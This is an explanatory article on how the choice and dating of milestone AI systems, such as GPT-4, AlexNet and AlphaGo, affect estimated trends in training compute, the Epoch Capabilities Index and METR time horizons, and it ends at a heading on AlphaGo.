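# Which AI systems are used to date progress in machine learning, and how the choice changes the trend

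## What is measured when progress in machine learning is dated

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which programs acquire abilities from data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Accounts of its recent history usually focus on a few well-known systems, such as AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012; AlphaGo, the Go program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016; GPT-4, a language model from 2023; and o1, a language model from 2024. A milestone system is a trained system that an author or a dataset's compilers consider important enough to mark a point in this history. Because milestones have dates, people can draw a trend line through them to estimate the speed of progress, but the estimate depends a good deal on which systems they include.

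One measure of progress is the amount of computation used to train a system. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* (2018) charted 15 well-known results and gave a doubling time of 3.4 months from 2012 onward. A 2022 count of more than 100 systems gave about six months. Over several years, this difference becomes large. OpenAI's headline figure was 300,000-fold growth, which is a little over 18 doublings and takes about 62 months at the faster pace. At the slower pace, computation would grow about 1,300-fold in the same period.

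### Inputs and capabilities

Charts of progress in machine learning plot either an input to training or a result of it. Training compute is an input. It is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) that the hardware performs while a model trains, and most datasets count only the final training run. OpenAI used a larger unit, the petaflop/s-day, which is 10^15 operations per second for a day, or about 8.6 × 10^19 FLOP. It chose compute because compute is unusually easy to quantify, whereas new algorithms and data are hard to track. OpenAI also warned that massive compute sometimes only exposes the shortcomings of current algorithms, so an accurate compute trend can still be a poor guide to the results of training.

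The other kind of quantity is capability, and the obvious way to measure it is with a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks with a score. Any one benchmark covers a narrow range of difficulty. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) points out that OpenAI's early language models GPT and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 was much better than GPT. Similarly, o1 and its successor o3 would probably both score very highly on WinoGrande, an older and easier test. A benchmark often goes from too hard to too easy within a few years, sometimes within months, so it can measure only a short part of a long trend. Most of the argument about the pace of progress now relies on two measures intended to cover longer periods, the Epoch Capabilities Index and METR's time horizon.

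### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research institute Epoch AI publishes the index, ECI for short, using the method that Ho and colleagues describe. It borrows from item response theory, the statistics that examiners use to compare pupils who sat different papers. Each AI model has an ability C. Each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α. The expected score of a model on a benchmark is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

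so a model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Nobody sets the abilities or difficulties by hand. The fitting procedure searches for the values of C, D and α that together best reproduce all the published scores. Two models that never took the same test can still end up on one scale, because other models link the tests they did take. The links are fairly sparse: Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible pairs. Release dates and training compute play no part in the fit. If ability rises steadily over time, that is a finding and not something the method assumed.

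A benchmark's slope describes how sharply it separates models whose ability is near its difficulty. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty, 145.4 on the index. On WeirdML, with a slope of 0.08, a model needs about 35 more points of ability to raise its expected score from 20% to 80%. On ARC-AGI, with a slope of 0.21, it needs about 13. The same gain in ability can therefore raise scores much more on one benchmark than on the other, which is a good reason not to date progress from a single benchmark.

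The scale's zero and unit are conventions, because the data don't determine them. Adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty leaves the predicted scores the same, and so does doubling them all and halving the slopes. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in June 2024, at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, at 150, so one point is a twentieth of the distance between them. Under the convention in Ho and colleagues' paper, the June 2024 Sonnet had an ability of 1.81 and GPT-5, at its high setting, 2.65. Because the zero is arbitrary, it makes no sense to call GPT-5 "15% more capable" than Claude 3.5 Sonnet because it scores 150 rather than 130. Epoch AI notes that scores can also drift a little for models with no new results, because each update refits everything jointly.

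According to Epoch AI, a 10-point jump should in theory be as impressive from 100 to 110 as from 140 to 150. Lewis (2026) disputes this in *General capability*. The S-shaped curve in the equation converts benchmark scores into distances between models. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, the curve assumes that a rise from 27% to 50% is worth one unit and a rise from 50% to 88% is worth two. Curves of other shapes can fit the scores just as well and would space the same models differently. If each benchmark can have a curve of its own shape, the scores determine only the order of the models, not the distances between them.

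Lewis thinks the choice of curve matters little to the chart's overall shape. He worries more about what the index measures, which is a propensity to answer benchmark questions correctly. Benchmark writers target tasks that current models can nearly do, and nobody knows how that propensity translates into general ability. Ho and colleagues also grant that no single number captures a model's abilities. In their data, Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark. Several of them did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which tests multimodal skills, while Google's Gemini models did better than predicted there. Changing the mix of tests can narrow or widen the gaps between models' scores even if the models don't change.

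The objection matters less for the claim that a model set a record on the index, which requires only the order of the models, than for the claim that progress ran twice as fast after some date as before it. The second claim requires equal steps on the index to mean equal gains, which the fit cannot establish.

### METR's 50% time horizon

METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, measures AI capability in human working time. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that an AI agent is expected to complete with a given reliability. The headline version uses a reliability of 50%.

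The people come first. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, assembled 170 tasks, nearly all of them in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and had skilled professionals attempt most of them against the clock. The shortest took seconds (which of these four files is a shell script?). One of the longer ones, speeding up a program that tests trading strategies, took eight hours. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful human times, an average taken on the logarithms. Then each AI model, equipped with tools, attempted each task about eight times, and every run counted as a success or a failure. Finally, for each model, the researchers fitted a curve of the same S-shape to the chance of success against the logarithm of human time:

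chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the horizon. When t equals h, the exponent is zero, so the chance of success is one half.

For a hypothetical agent with a 50% horizon of one hour and a β of 0.6 for each doubling of task length, the curve predicts success on 65% of half-hour attempts and 23% of four-hour attempts. Predicted success reaches 80% at 12 minutes, a fifth of the 50% horizon. That ratio is realistic, since Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

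An agent with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a person two hours, however long the agent itself works, but its chance of success varies from task to task. METR reports that GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded at around a third of tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, always failed at around a third and had mixed results on the rest. The human times also reflect people who are new to the project. When Kwa and colleagues timed a few repairs to METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it.

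These problems make the level of any one horizon uncertain. Kwa and colleagues argue that the slope over time is more reliable, because tasks that happen to be easy for AI raise every model's horizon together. METR also calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable with the current suite, even though its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31.

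Equal steps on METR's chart do not always represent equal increases in difficulty either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) re-analyses METR's data without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises evenly with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. In this analysis, difficulty rises roughly evenly over most of the range but hardly at all between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains and cover the same height on the chart. The paper does not dispute the exponential growth itself.

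The two capability measures are correlated. Ho and colleagues found that the ability score accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. When the ECI launched, a 5-point increase corresponded to roughly one doubling of the horizon.

### From a slope to a doubling time

A quantity that multiplies by the same factor every year makes a curve that shoots upward on an ordinary chart and a straight line on a chart of its logarithms. Analysts therefore take the base-10 logarithm of each system's compute, plot it against the release date and fit a line by least squares: of all possible lines, they keep the one with the smallest sum of squared vertical gaps to the points. The slope comes out in orders of magnitude (factors of ten) a year. A doubling is log10(2), or 0.301, of an order of magnitude, which gives

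doubling time in years = 0.301 / slope

A slope of 1.06 gives a doubling time of 0.301 / 1.06 = 0.284 years, or 3.4 months, which is OpenAI's figure. A six-month doubling time corresponds to a slope of 0.60, or about fourfold growth a year.

Kwa and colleagues also used a logarithmic scale for time horizons, which changes how large an advance looks. Lewis gives the horizons of the successive Anthropic models Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 as 293 and 719 minutes. In minutes, that update is a bigger advance than all the progress from the first computer to Opus 4.5, but on the logarithmic scale it is about 1.3 doublings. The ECI needs no logarithm because its points already behave more like doublings than like minutes. Its trends are therefore given in points per year, and it has no meaningful doubling time.

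### Why the first and last systems pull hardest

The least-squares slope has a simple formula. Write t for a system's date and y for its plotted value, and take the distance of each from its average. Then

slope = sum of (t − average t)(y − average y) / sum of (t − average t)²

A system's effect on the slope of the trend line is proportional to how far its date lies from the average date. Suppose five systems appear a year apart, exactly on a line where the base-10 logarithm of compute rises by 0.6 a year. Their distances from the average date are −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 years, and the squares of these distances add up to 10. If the last system had used ten times the compute, its logarithm would be higher by 1, so the slope would rise by 2/10, to 0.8, and the doubling time would fall from 6 months to 4.5. The same change to the middle system would move the whole line up slightly without changing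 the slope. If the first system had instead used a tenth of the compute, the slope would also rise to 0.8.

The effect can be much larger in real records, which are less regular. One example is Epoch AI's ECI data, which separate reasoning models from the rest. A reasoning model is a language model trained with reinforcement learning (trial and error, with a reward for success) to work through a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. The first were OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, released in September 2024. Epoch AI lists ten non-reasoning models that each scored higher on release than every earlier non-reasoning model. A line fitted to all ten rises 6.4 points a year, consistent with the 6 that Epoch AI reports. The last column of the table gives the slope of the line refitted without that row's model.

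| Model | Release date | ECI | Slope without it (points a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | 126.19 | 10.8 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 29 February 2024 | 126.51 | 6.0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 9 April 2024 | 127.61 | 6.2 |
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | 128.80 | 6.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20 June 2024 | 130.00 | 6.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 24 September 2024 | 132.69 | 6.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new version) | 22 October 2024 | 134.29 | 6.3 |
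| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 11 December 2024 | 135.16 | 6.2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash (new version) | 5 February 2025 | 135.80 | 6.2 |
| GPT-4.5 | 27 February 2025 | 137.63 | 5.8 |

GPT-4 has a large effect on the slope, while each of the other nine models hardly matters on its own. It comes almost a year before the next model, accounts for 58% of the sum in the denominator of the slope formula, and by itself keeps the slope down. Its score is also among the least certain in the table, with a 90% interval from Epoch AI of 120.8 to 130.1. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) uses unweighted least squares, which gives uncertain scores as much weight as more certain ones. If GPT-4's score is moved to the bottom of its interval and the other nine are left unchanged, the line rises 8.8 points a year. If it is moved to the top, the line rises 4.7 points a year.

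## How a system comes to count as a milestone

GPT-4 affects that line so much because someone chose to put it on the list and to date it to March 2023. General histories of machine learning tend to use the same ten or so systems and repeat a familiar claim about each.

| Marker | Year | What it was | What people usually take it to mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptron | 1958 | Frank Rosenblatt's trainable pattern recogniser | Early proof that a neural network can learn from examples |
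| Backpropagation | 1986 | A paper on a training method | Practical training of networks with several layers |
| AlexNet | 2012 | An image classifier | The start of deep learning |
| AlphaGo | 2015–16 | A Go program | Victory over top human players; also the start of very large training runs |
| Transformer | 2017 | A paper on a network design | The origin of today's language models |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | A language model | New abilities from a larger scale |
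| ChatGPT | 2022 | A product built on a language model | Mass use |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | A language model | The first model above 10^25 FLOP |
| o1 | 2024 | A language model | The start of reasoning models |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2025 | A reasoning model with downloadable weights | The spread of reasoning models beyond the leading American companies |

Backpropagation and the Transformer are methods. Charts can't plot a method, so they plot the model its inventors trained to demonstrate it. For the Transformer, this was a 2017 translation model, small by later standards. The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025*, an annual survey from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, describes the Transformer as widely credited with sparking the large language model revolution. That claim is about later models, so the translation model's compute is no evidence for or against it. AlexNet and AlphaGo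 support a narrower, more easily checked claim that a machine could do a certain thing by a certain date.

Stanford HAI distinguishes between AI systems, which are products such as ChatGPT, and AI models, which are sets of learned parameters such as GPT-4. ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 is a good date for mass use, but it is too late to date the underlying model's capabilities, because that model had finished training early that year.

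### Epoch AI's notability criteria

Most estimates of a trend use longer lists of systems. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues compiled 123 milestone systems, mainly from papers, for *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022). A paper had to include an explicit learning component, report experimental results and advance the state of the art. It also had to meet at least one of four criteria: over 1,000 citations, historical importance, an important advance on the state of the art, or deployment in a notable context. For systems from 2020 onward, the team found these criteria too hard to assess and instead made what it called "a subjective selection".

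Epoch AI's database grew out of this list and calls its milestone systems "notable". By early 2024, a system no longer had to advance the state of the art to be included. According to the *Epoch Database Guide*, it needed only one of four things: a state-of-the-art improvement on a recognised benchmark, over 1,000 citations, historical relevance or significant use.

The version of June 2026 is in Epoch AI's *Inclusion*, a page of the database's documentation. Any model in the database needs reliable documentation and a learning component, and somebody must actually have trained it. It then counts as notable if it meets any of these criteria:

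- over 5,000 citations;
- a training cost over $1 million in 2023 dollars, or at least 1% of the cost of the most expensive model to date, whichever is greater;
- over one million monthly active users;
- state-of-the-art performance;
- an equivalent level of historical significance;
- at least equal notability in the judgement of Epoch AI's staff.

State-of-the-art performance normally means the best result on a recognised benchmark. A benchmark counts as recognised if it has 100 citations, has ten submissions from at least three research groups, or was published in a reputable peer-reviewed venue. Staff can also accept other convincing evidence, as they did for the weather model GraphCast, whose developers compared it with rival models on a weather database that is not a benchmark. Historical significance covers neural networks that did worse than other techniques of their day but directly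 influenced later work. Under the last criterion, staff discretion, a model could qualify by giving the best performance for its cost on an important task, even without the highest score.

Epoch AI illustrates the rules with four cases. *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*, the paper on a program that learned to play Atari games, qualifies easily, with over 5,000 citations and a state-of-the-art result. SNARC, a learning machine that Marvin Minsky built in 1951, also qualifies. It has no paper of its own, but other sources confirm that it existed, and it was one of the first neural learning systems. Epoch AI considers Minsky's thesis on the theory of such machines historically significant but excludes it because it contains no trained model. *Scaling scaling laws with board games* reports trained models but does not qualify, because the models were small, the paper has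 too few citations, and the research was meant to examine how results change with scale, not to set a record.

Epoch AI has published two different citation thresholds for notability. Its documentation gave 5,000 in June 2026, but the database's landing page still gave 1,000 in July. Epoch AI's *Changelog* didn't explain the difference as of May 2026, when it had three entries, the latest from July 2025, and none mentioned citations. A paper with 3,000 citations and no other distinction is therefore notable under the landing page's threshold but not under the documentation's.

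### Rules based on compute, records and names

Other rules require less judgement. Until the summer of 2026, Epoch AI defined a frontier model as one that ranked in the top ten for training compute when it was released. It has since cut the number to five, so older and newer charts of "frontier models" may cover different sets of models. Under either definition, the compute needed to qualify rises as developers train larger models.

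A fixed compute threshold captures more models every year. Epoch AI calls models trained with more than 10^23 FLOP "large-scale", and the EU AI Act uses a threshold of 10^25. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025) counted over 30 models above 10^25 FLOP by June 2025, and *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028. If the threshold is instead set at a tenth of the largest training run so far, the same forecast gives a steady 14 to 16 new models a year.

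A fixed threshold is a poor basis for a growth rate because it excludes all but the exceptional early models while including ordinary later ones. Suppose that one year's models are spread evenly, on a logarithmic scale, from 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP and the next year's from 10^23 to 10^25. The average rises by one order of magnitude, from 10^23 to 10^24. A threshold of 10^23 excludes the lower half of the first year's models, which raises that year's average to 10^23.5, so growth appears to be only half an order of magnitude.

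Under one rule, a model counts as a milestone if it exceeds every earlier model in compute or in a capability score. Sevilla and colleagues used this rule as a check on their main results but advised against fitting trends to compute records, because outliers are likely to dominate them. A single exceptionally large training run excludes every later model that doesn't exceed it. GPT-3, the largest model of 2020, used only about 1.5 times as much compute as DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero had in 2017, by an estimate that Sevilla and colleagues cite. Under a top-ten rule, AlphaGo Zero would have filled only one of the ten places, and smaller models could still have qualified.

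Many informal charts use a developer's main releases, such as GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4, and leave out the versions in between. This method is easy to follow, but it means the developer's marketing department decides what counts as a generation. For instance, Anthropic released two models called Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in June and October 2024. Both set capability records among non-reasoning models, but a list of names would count them as one model.

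Llama 2-70B, a language model that Meta released on 18 July 2023, shows how much these rules differ. Epoch AI's *Records*, a guide to the database's fields, uses it as the running example. Its training compute is estimated at 7.7 × 10^23 FLOP based on the hours of chip time, and at 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP based on the number of parameters and the amount of text.

| Rule | How Llama 2-70B fares | Result |
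|---|---|---|
| Milestone rule of 2022 | 16,911 citations, but Epoch AI does not credit it with a state-of-the-art result; from 2020 on, a subjective decision | Unclear |
| Epoch AI's notability criteria | Meets four: citations, training cost, use and historical significance | In |
| Top five by compute at release | Epoch AI leaves the "frontier" field blank | Out |
| Above 10^23 FLOP | About eight times the threshold | In |
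| Above 10^25 FLOP | Less than a tenth of the threshold | Out |
| Within a factor of ten of the largest run | GPT-4 had passed 10^25 four months earlier | Out |
| Compute record | GPT-4 had used more | Out |
| Capability record (ECI) | GPT-4 held the record until February 2024 | Out |
| Mainline named releases | The largest model of Meta's second Llama generation | In, unless the chart follows only OpenAI |

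A well-known, heavily cited model can count as notable on four grounds without meeting any test for being at the leading edge. A trend fitted to notable models therefore describes prominent models, some of them far smaller than the largest models of their time.

Llama 2 also shows how a cost criterion can become stricter without anyone rewriting it. Epoch AI puts the model's cost at $1,102,561, just over the fixed minimum. The 1% clause raises that minimum once the most expensive model costs more than $100 million, and at about $110 million a model as cheap as Llama 2 would no longer meet it. By September 2025, Epoch AI put the cost of the most advanced models at hundreds of millions of dollars, so a new model with Llama 2's budget would have to qualify on other grounds.

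### What the lists miss

Citations take years to accumulate, so a list that relies on them needs another criterion for recent systems. Epoch AI aims to add the most prominent releases within days, but less prominent ones can take months. The selection of recent systems therefore depends most on publicity and the compilers' judgement. The newest and oldest systems also have the greatest leverage on the slope of a fitted trend.

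Stanford's AI Index gives some idea of the size of this effect because it publishes Epoch AI's updated counts of notable models each year. The 2025 edition, using data from March 2025, showed 105 notable models for 2023 and 61 for 2024, a fall of 42%, and suggested that larger training runs and more complex technology might explain the decline. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), using data from February 2026, shows 119 and 98 for the same years, a fall of 18%. More than half of the apparent decline had disappeared within eleven months. The new edition also reports a decline from 98 models in 2024 to 95 in 2025, which could easily disappear in the same way.

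Counts for older years have changed too. The figure for 2018 fell from 51 in the 2025 edition to 37 in the 2026 edition. Stanford HAI notes that Epoch AI continually adds models, but additions cannot explain a fall. A higher citation requirement could have caused it by removing papers with a few thousand citations, but neither organisation gives a reason. The 2026 edition warns that the list is "not a census of all AI models".

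The lag also affects whose models appear on the list. The 2025 edition listed 55 notable models from industry in 2024 and none from academia. Stanford HAI cautioned that academic papers often take longer to gain recognition, and that Epoch AI may overlook releases from countries that receive less coverage. Sevilla and colleagues also worried that systems without an academic paper, or without one in English, might be missed, though they thought language mattered little.

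A notable system can't be plotted on a compute chart if its training compute is unknown. Epoch AI has training compute figures for 1,429 of 3,731 models, or 38%, and training cost figures for 225. The gaps are not random, since the AI Index of 2026 reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose parameter counts, dataset sizes and training times for several of their most resource-intensive models. Epoch AI fills some of the gaps with its own estimates and labels the least certain ones "speculative", meaning the true value may be up to 30 times higher or lower.

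For some language models, Epoch AI had too little information to estimate training compute directly, so it inferred the compute from benchmark scores. This is reasonable for judging whether a model has probably passed a legal threshold. It is a problem for measuring how much capability a given amount of compute produces, because the estimates already assume a relation between the two.

In June 2026 the database held 3,545 models, only 215 of them from before 2010. Epoch AI drew these earlier models from textbooks and reviews without a systematic search, so most are systems that later writers still found worth mentioning. As a result, the database includes many ordinary systems from the 2020s but few from the 1970s. The pre-2010 trend in Sevilla and colleagues' paper is based on 19 systems over 58 years.

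Researchers can continue selecting systems after the list is complete. Sevilla and colleagues removed five of their 123 systems because they used unusually little compute for their time, often in new areas such as poker and the card game Hanabi. They also split off a group of "large-scale" models, beginning with AlphaGo. In both cases they picked the systems by looking at the chart, then set a numerical threshold that reproduced the choice. They disclose this, and they tried other thresholds for the large-scale group, but a threshold chosen this way is not independent evidence that the two groups differ.

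These selection effects could push the estimated growth rate either way. Large models at the recent end of a chart should steepen the line and shorten the doubling time. But Sevilla and colleagues, whose sample was biased toward large, recent models, expected that adding more small experiments would have shortened the doubling time for recent years, because the largest models in their data had grown more slowly than the rest. For the years before deep learning, they expected a bigger sample to lengthen the doubling time slightly, since small old experiments are harder to find than small new ones.

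### Which date a system gets

A system on the list can usually be given several dates. AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015, DeepMind published its paper in January 2016, and the program beat Lee Sedol that March. Sevilla and colleagues date the version that played Fan Hui to September 2015. The Lee Sedol match came six months later, and training compute doubled in roughly that time at the growth rate they found, so the choice of date changes the ratio of AlphaGo's compute to the trend by about a factor of two.

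The paper dates AlphaZero, DeepMind's later program for Go, chess and shogi, to December 2018 in its text and December 2017 in a table. The preprint came out in 2017 and the journal article in 2018. At the trend's rate of growth, that one-year gap is about two doublings, or a factor of four.

Epoch AI's database has a single date column, which can hold the date of publication, announcement or release. Epoch AI enters the 15th if only the month is available and 1 July if only the year is. These approximations can matter when measuring a trend over two years, though not over seventy. Even a release can have more than one date. OpenAI released a preview of o1 on 12 September 2024, gave the full model to ChatGPT subscribers on 5 December and opened it to outside developers on 17 December. Epoch AI uses the last of these dates for o1 in its capability data.

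The gap is longer for GPT-4, which finished training in August 2022 and came out on 14 March 2023. March is the right date for studying what the public could use, while August is better for studying what a laboratory could build. Changing only GPT-4's date to 15 August 2022 in the previous section's table of ten non-reasoning models lowers the slope from 6.4 points a year to 4.6.

That calculation is lopsided because the other nine models also finished training before their release. If the wait between training and release were the same for every model, using training dates would move the whole line to the left without changing its slope. The slope would change if the wait grew longer or shorter over time. If companies began to release models sooner after training, for example, capabilities would appear to grow faster on a chart of release dates than they did inside the laboratories. Epoch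 AI's database can't show whether this happened, because it has no column for the date training ended.

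## Jump, change of pace or new era: AlexNet and AlphaGo as test cases

People who call AlphaGo a breakthrough may mean that it was a discontinuity, a trend break or the start of a new era. It was a discontinuity, or jump, if it played far better than expected from the earlier trend. It was a trend break if Go programs improved faster afterward, changing the slope of the trend. It started a new era if a separate population of systems appeared alongside the old one, or if researchers switched to a new method. Any of these claims can be true without the others, so each needs its own evidence.

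*Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the AI futures research group AI Impacts extended until 2020, describes some clear cases of jumps and changes of pace in older technologies. Nuclear weapons brought a jump, putting the energy released per weight of explosive about 7,000 years ahead of its trend. Land speed records changed pace without much of a jump. Just after the first jet-propelled car, they began to rise by 164 mph a year instead of 1.8, but no record was ten years ahead of the linear trend through all earlier ones. Superconductors had both a jump and a change of pace. In 1987 the compound YBa2Cu3O7 put the highest known superconducting temperature 140 years ahead of trend, and the average yearly gain rose from 0.41 to 5.7 kelvin.

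Sevilla and colleagues found that growth in training compute sped up around 2010 with no noticeable jump. The possible new era covers only their large-scale group of models, which starts with AlphaGo, because compute for the other models kept growing at its old pace. They call this division into eras one of the "more speculative contributions" of their paper.

### Measuring a jump in years

AI Impacts measures a jump by how early it came:

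discontinuity in years = (observed value − extrapolated value) / earlier yearly rate

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives a worked example. A quantity stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year, so on trend it would be 610 today. A new invention takes it to 800, which is 190 units above the trend, or 95 years of progress at the old rate.

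The size of a jump is calculated by dividing by the earlier rate of progress, so the slower that rate, the larger the jump. If the same quantity had been rising by only half a unit a year, the same invention would have been 395 years early. The size also depends on the assumed shape of the trend. If the quantity had gone from 590 to 600 in the five years before the last measurement, treating that growth as exponential would give a jump of about 81 years instead of 95.

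AI Impacts measures a jump as the number of years the progress would have taken at the earlier rate, minus the years that actually passed. It calls a jump of 10 to 100 years moderate and one of 100 years or more large. A long standstill followed by a sudden return to the trend line doesn't count, because the formula subtracts the years of standstill. The formula needs at least two earlier points to calculate the earlier rate. If one new point lies far above the trend line, AI Impacts usually keeps the old rate for judging the next point. If that point is also far above the line, AI Impacts starts a new, faster trend.

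These rules leave much to judgement. The researchers choose which stretch of the past counts as the current trend, and they calculate its rate from the first and last points of that stretch, not from a fitted line. They call a jump robust if they judge that the new point clearly departs from an established trend. If the earlier data are sparse or erratic, a point far from the line is not very surprising. AI Impacts found 88 jumps of ten years or more in 38 trends, but considered only 20 of them robust. It also looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so its counts give at most a loose upper bound on how common jumps are elsewhere.

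An invention can be a jump on one measure and unremarkable on another. Nuclear weapons do not appear to have clearly improved the cost-effectiveness of explosives, although AI Impacts considers the evidence weak. Penicillin is among the most famous drugs, but it did not put the decline in American syphilis deaths even ten years ahead of its trend. A claim that an AI system was a discontinuity therefore has to include the metric, preferably one that somebody chose before looking at the graph.

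### AlexNet's margin in 2012

AlexNet became famous through the ImageNet competition, an annual contest in which programs labelled photographs. The usual score was the top-5 error rate, the share of images for which the correct label was not among a program's five best guesses. The best entry had an error rate of 28.2% in the first contest, in 2010, and 25.8% in 2011, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet*. Manning's book chapter *The AlexNet Moment* reports that AlexNet reached about 15% in 2012, while methods that relied on hand-designed features remained at about 26%.

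The 11-point margin compares AlexNet with its rivals of the same year. Whether AlexNet was a discontinuity depends on how it compares with the trend, which implied an error rate of about 23.4% in 2012. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* makes this comparison on three scales. Raw error is the simplest, but AI Impacts doubts that it should fall in a straight line, since going from 50% to 49% is presumably easier than going from 2% to 1%. AI Impacts therefore also uses the logarithm and the reciprocal of the error rate, which give more weight to gains at low error.

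The study uses an error rate of 16.4% for AlexNet, not the better-known 15.3%, which the team achieved with extra training images. The table repeats the study's calculation from the contest results and adds the same calculation for 15.3%. The last column gives the error rate AlexNet would have needed to count as a ten-year discontinuity.

| Scale | Gain 2010–11 | Gain 2011–12 | Jump at 16.4% error | Jump at 15.3% error | Error needed for a ten-year jump |
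|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate (percentage points) | 2.4 | 9.4 | 2.9 years | 3.4 years | Impossible (below zero) |
| Logarithm of error (base 2) | 0.128 | 0.654 | 4.1 years | 4.9 years | 9.7% |
| 1 / error (error in percent) | 0.0033 | 0.0222 | 5.7 years | 7.1 years | 13.3% |

AI Impacts rounds its results to three, four and six years of extra progress on its three scales, and concludes that AlexNet was not a ten-year discontinuity on any of them. No program could have met that threshold on the raw scale, because error had been falling by 2.4 points a year and eleven years of progress in a single year would have taken it below zero. AI Impacts chose the threshold for technologies such as ships and bridges, many of which improved slowly. Three to six years of extra progress at once is a lot in a field where a single year brings visible progress.

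The more serious weakness is that the contest had run only twice before AlexNet, so the "trend" is a single difference between two winning scores. If the best entry of 2011 had done one percentage point worse, the three scales would give jumps of about 6, 9 and 12 years, compared with about 1.5, 2 and 3 years if it had done one point better. AI Impacts itself describes the shape of the earlier curve as entirely ambiguous. Image recognition had a longer history, including a similar contest, Pascal VOC, that ran from 2005. But that contest had its own images and scores, so its results cannot simply extend the ImageNet trend back in time.

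The evidence suggests that AlexNet was well ahead of a very short trend, though nobody can estimate its lead to within a factor of two or three. The study's data end in 2012, so they can't show whether image recognition improved faster afterwards. They also aren't evidence for or against the more common claim that AlexNet started deep learning.

### Did deep learning begin in 2012?

Deep learning means training neural networks with many layers. AlexNet combined three things people associate with deep learning: a large network, training on graphics processors (GPUs), and a clear win over older techniques. Sevilla and colleagues argue in an appendix that each of these existed before AlexNet, and they prefer to date the start of deep learning to 2010.

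Researchers were using GPUs for machine learning before AlexNet. Steinkraus and colleagues explained their usefulness in 2005, and a year later Chellapilla and colleagues used them to train convolutional networks, the type AlexNet belongs to. By 2009 Raina and colleagues had used GPUs to train a network with 100 million parameters, which Sevilla and colleagues count as at least as large as AlexNet. From 2010 onward, Dan Cireşan and colleagues built networks with up to nine hidden layers, compared with eight layers in AlexNet.

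Neural networks had also been beating other methods before AlexNet. Cireşan's group made large improvements on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, in 2010 and 2011. In 2010, Mikolov and colleagues outdid all competitors on a language task based on the Wall Street Journal. Cireşan's networks then won a traffic-sign recognition competition against entrants using traditional techniques. Sevilla and colleagues add that drastic improvements over earlier results are not rare in machine learning, so the size of AlexNet's win alone does not set it apart.

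Sevilla and colleagues' best evidence comes from speech recognition. In 2009 Li Deng, Dong Yu and Geoffrey Hinton organised a workshop on deep learning for speech recognition. Its description suggested that the field would need deep networks to overcome its difficulties. By 2012 researchers from four leading speech laboratories had published a paper on their "shared view" that such networks would bring major advances. Sevilla and colleagues conclude that this view became dominant in the field between 2009 and early 2012, before the ImageNet contest that September.

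Jürgen Schmidhuber, who led the Swiss laboratory where Cireşan worked, makes a more pointed claim of priority. He calls Cireşan's network DanNet and credits it with starting the deep learning revolution in computer vision, because it won four image contests before AlexNet won ImageNet. His claim about who was first is hard to dismiss, and Appendix D of Sevilla and colleagues' paper, which repeatedly cites the same group's results, largely supports it.

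People who date the new era from 2012 can still argue that AlexNet changed what the field did. The Manning chapter describes a result that stunned the AI community, in a contest where researchers had spent years designing features by hand. An earlier network that few researchers copied doesn't refute this claim, because influence depends on what other people did next. Speech recognition is a stronger objection, because the leading groups there had changed direction before AlexNet. This makes 2012 easier to defend for computer vision than for machine learning as a whole.

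For the trend in training compute, the choice hardly matters. Sevilla and colleagues fitted the line with both starting dates:

| Deep learning starts in | Doubling time before | Doubling time after | 95% interval for the later period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 21.3 months (19 systems) | 5.6 months (98 systems) | 5.0 to 6.2 months |
| 2012 | 19.6 months (26 systems) | 5.7 months (91 systems) | 4.9 to 6.7 months |

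Compute grew more than three times as fast in the later period, whether deep learning is dated from 2010 or 2012. The acceleration is therefore a fairly solid finding that does not depend on which period includes AlexNet. But the compute data cannot settle which date is right, because only seven systems change periods when the boundary moves, and both dates fit the data.

### How far ahead of other Go programs was AlphaGo?

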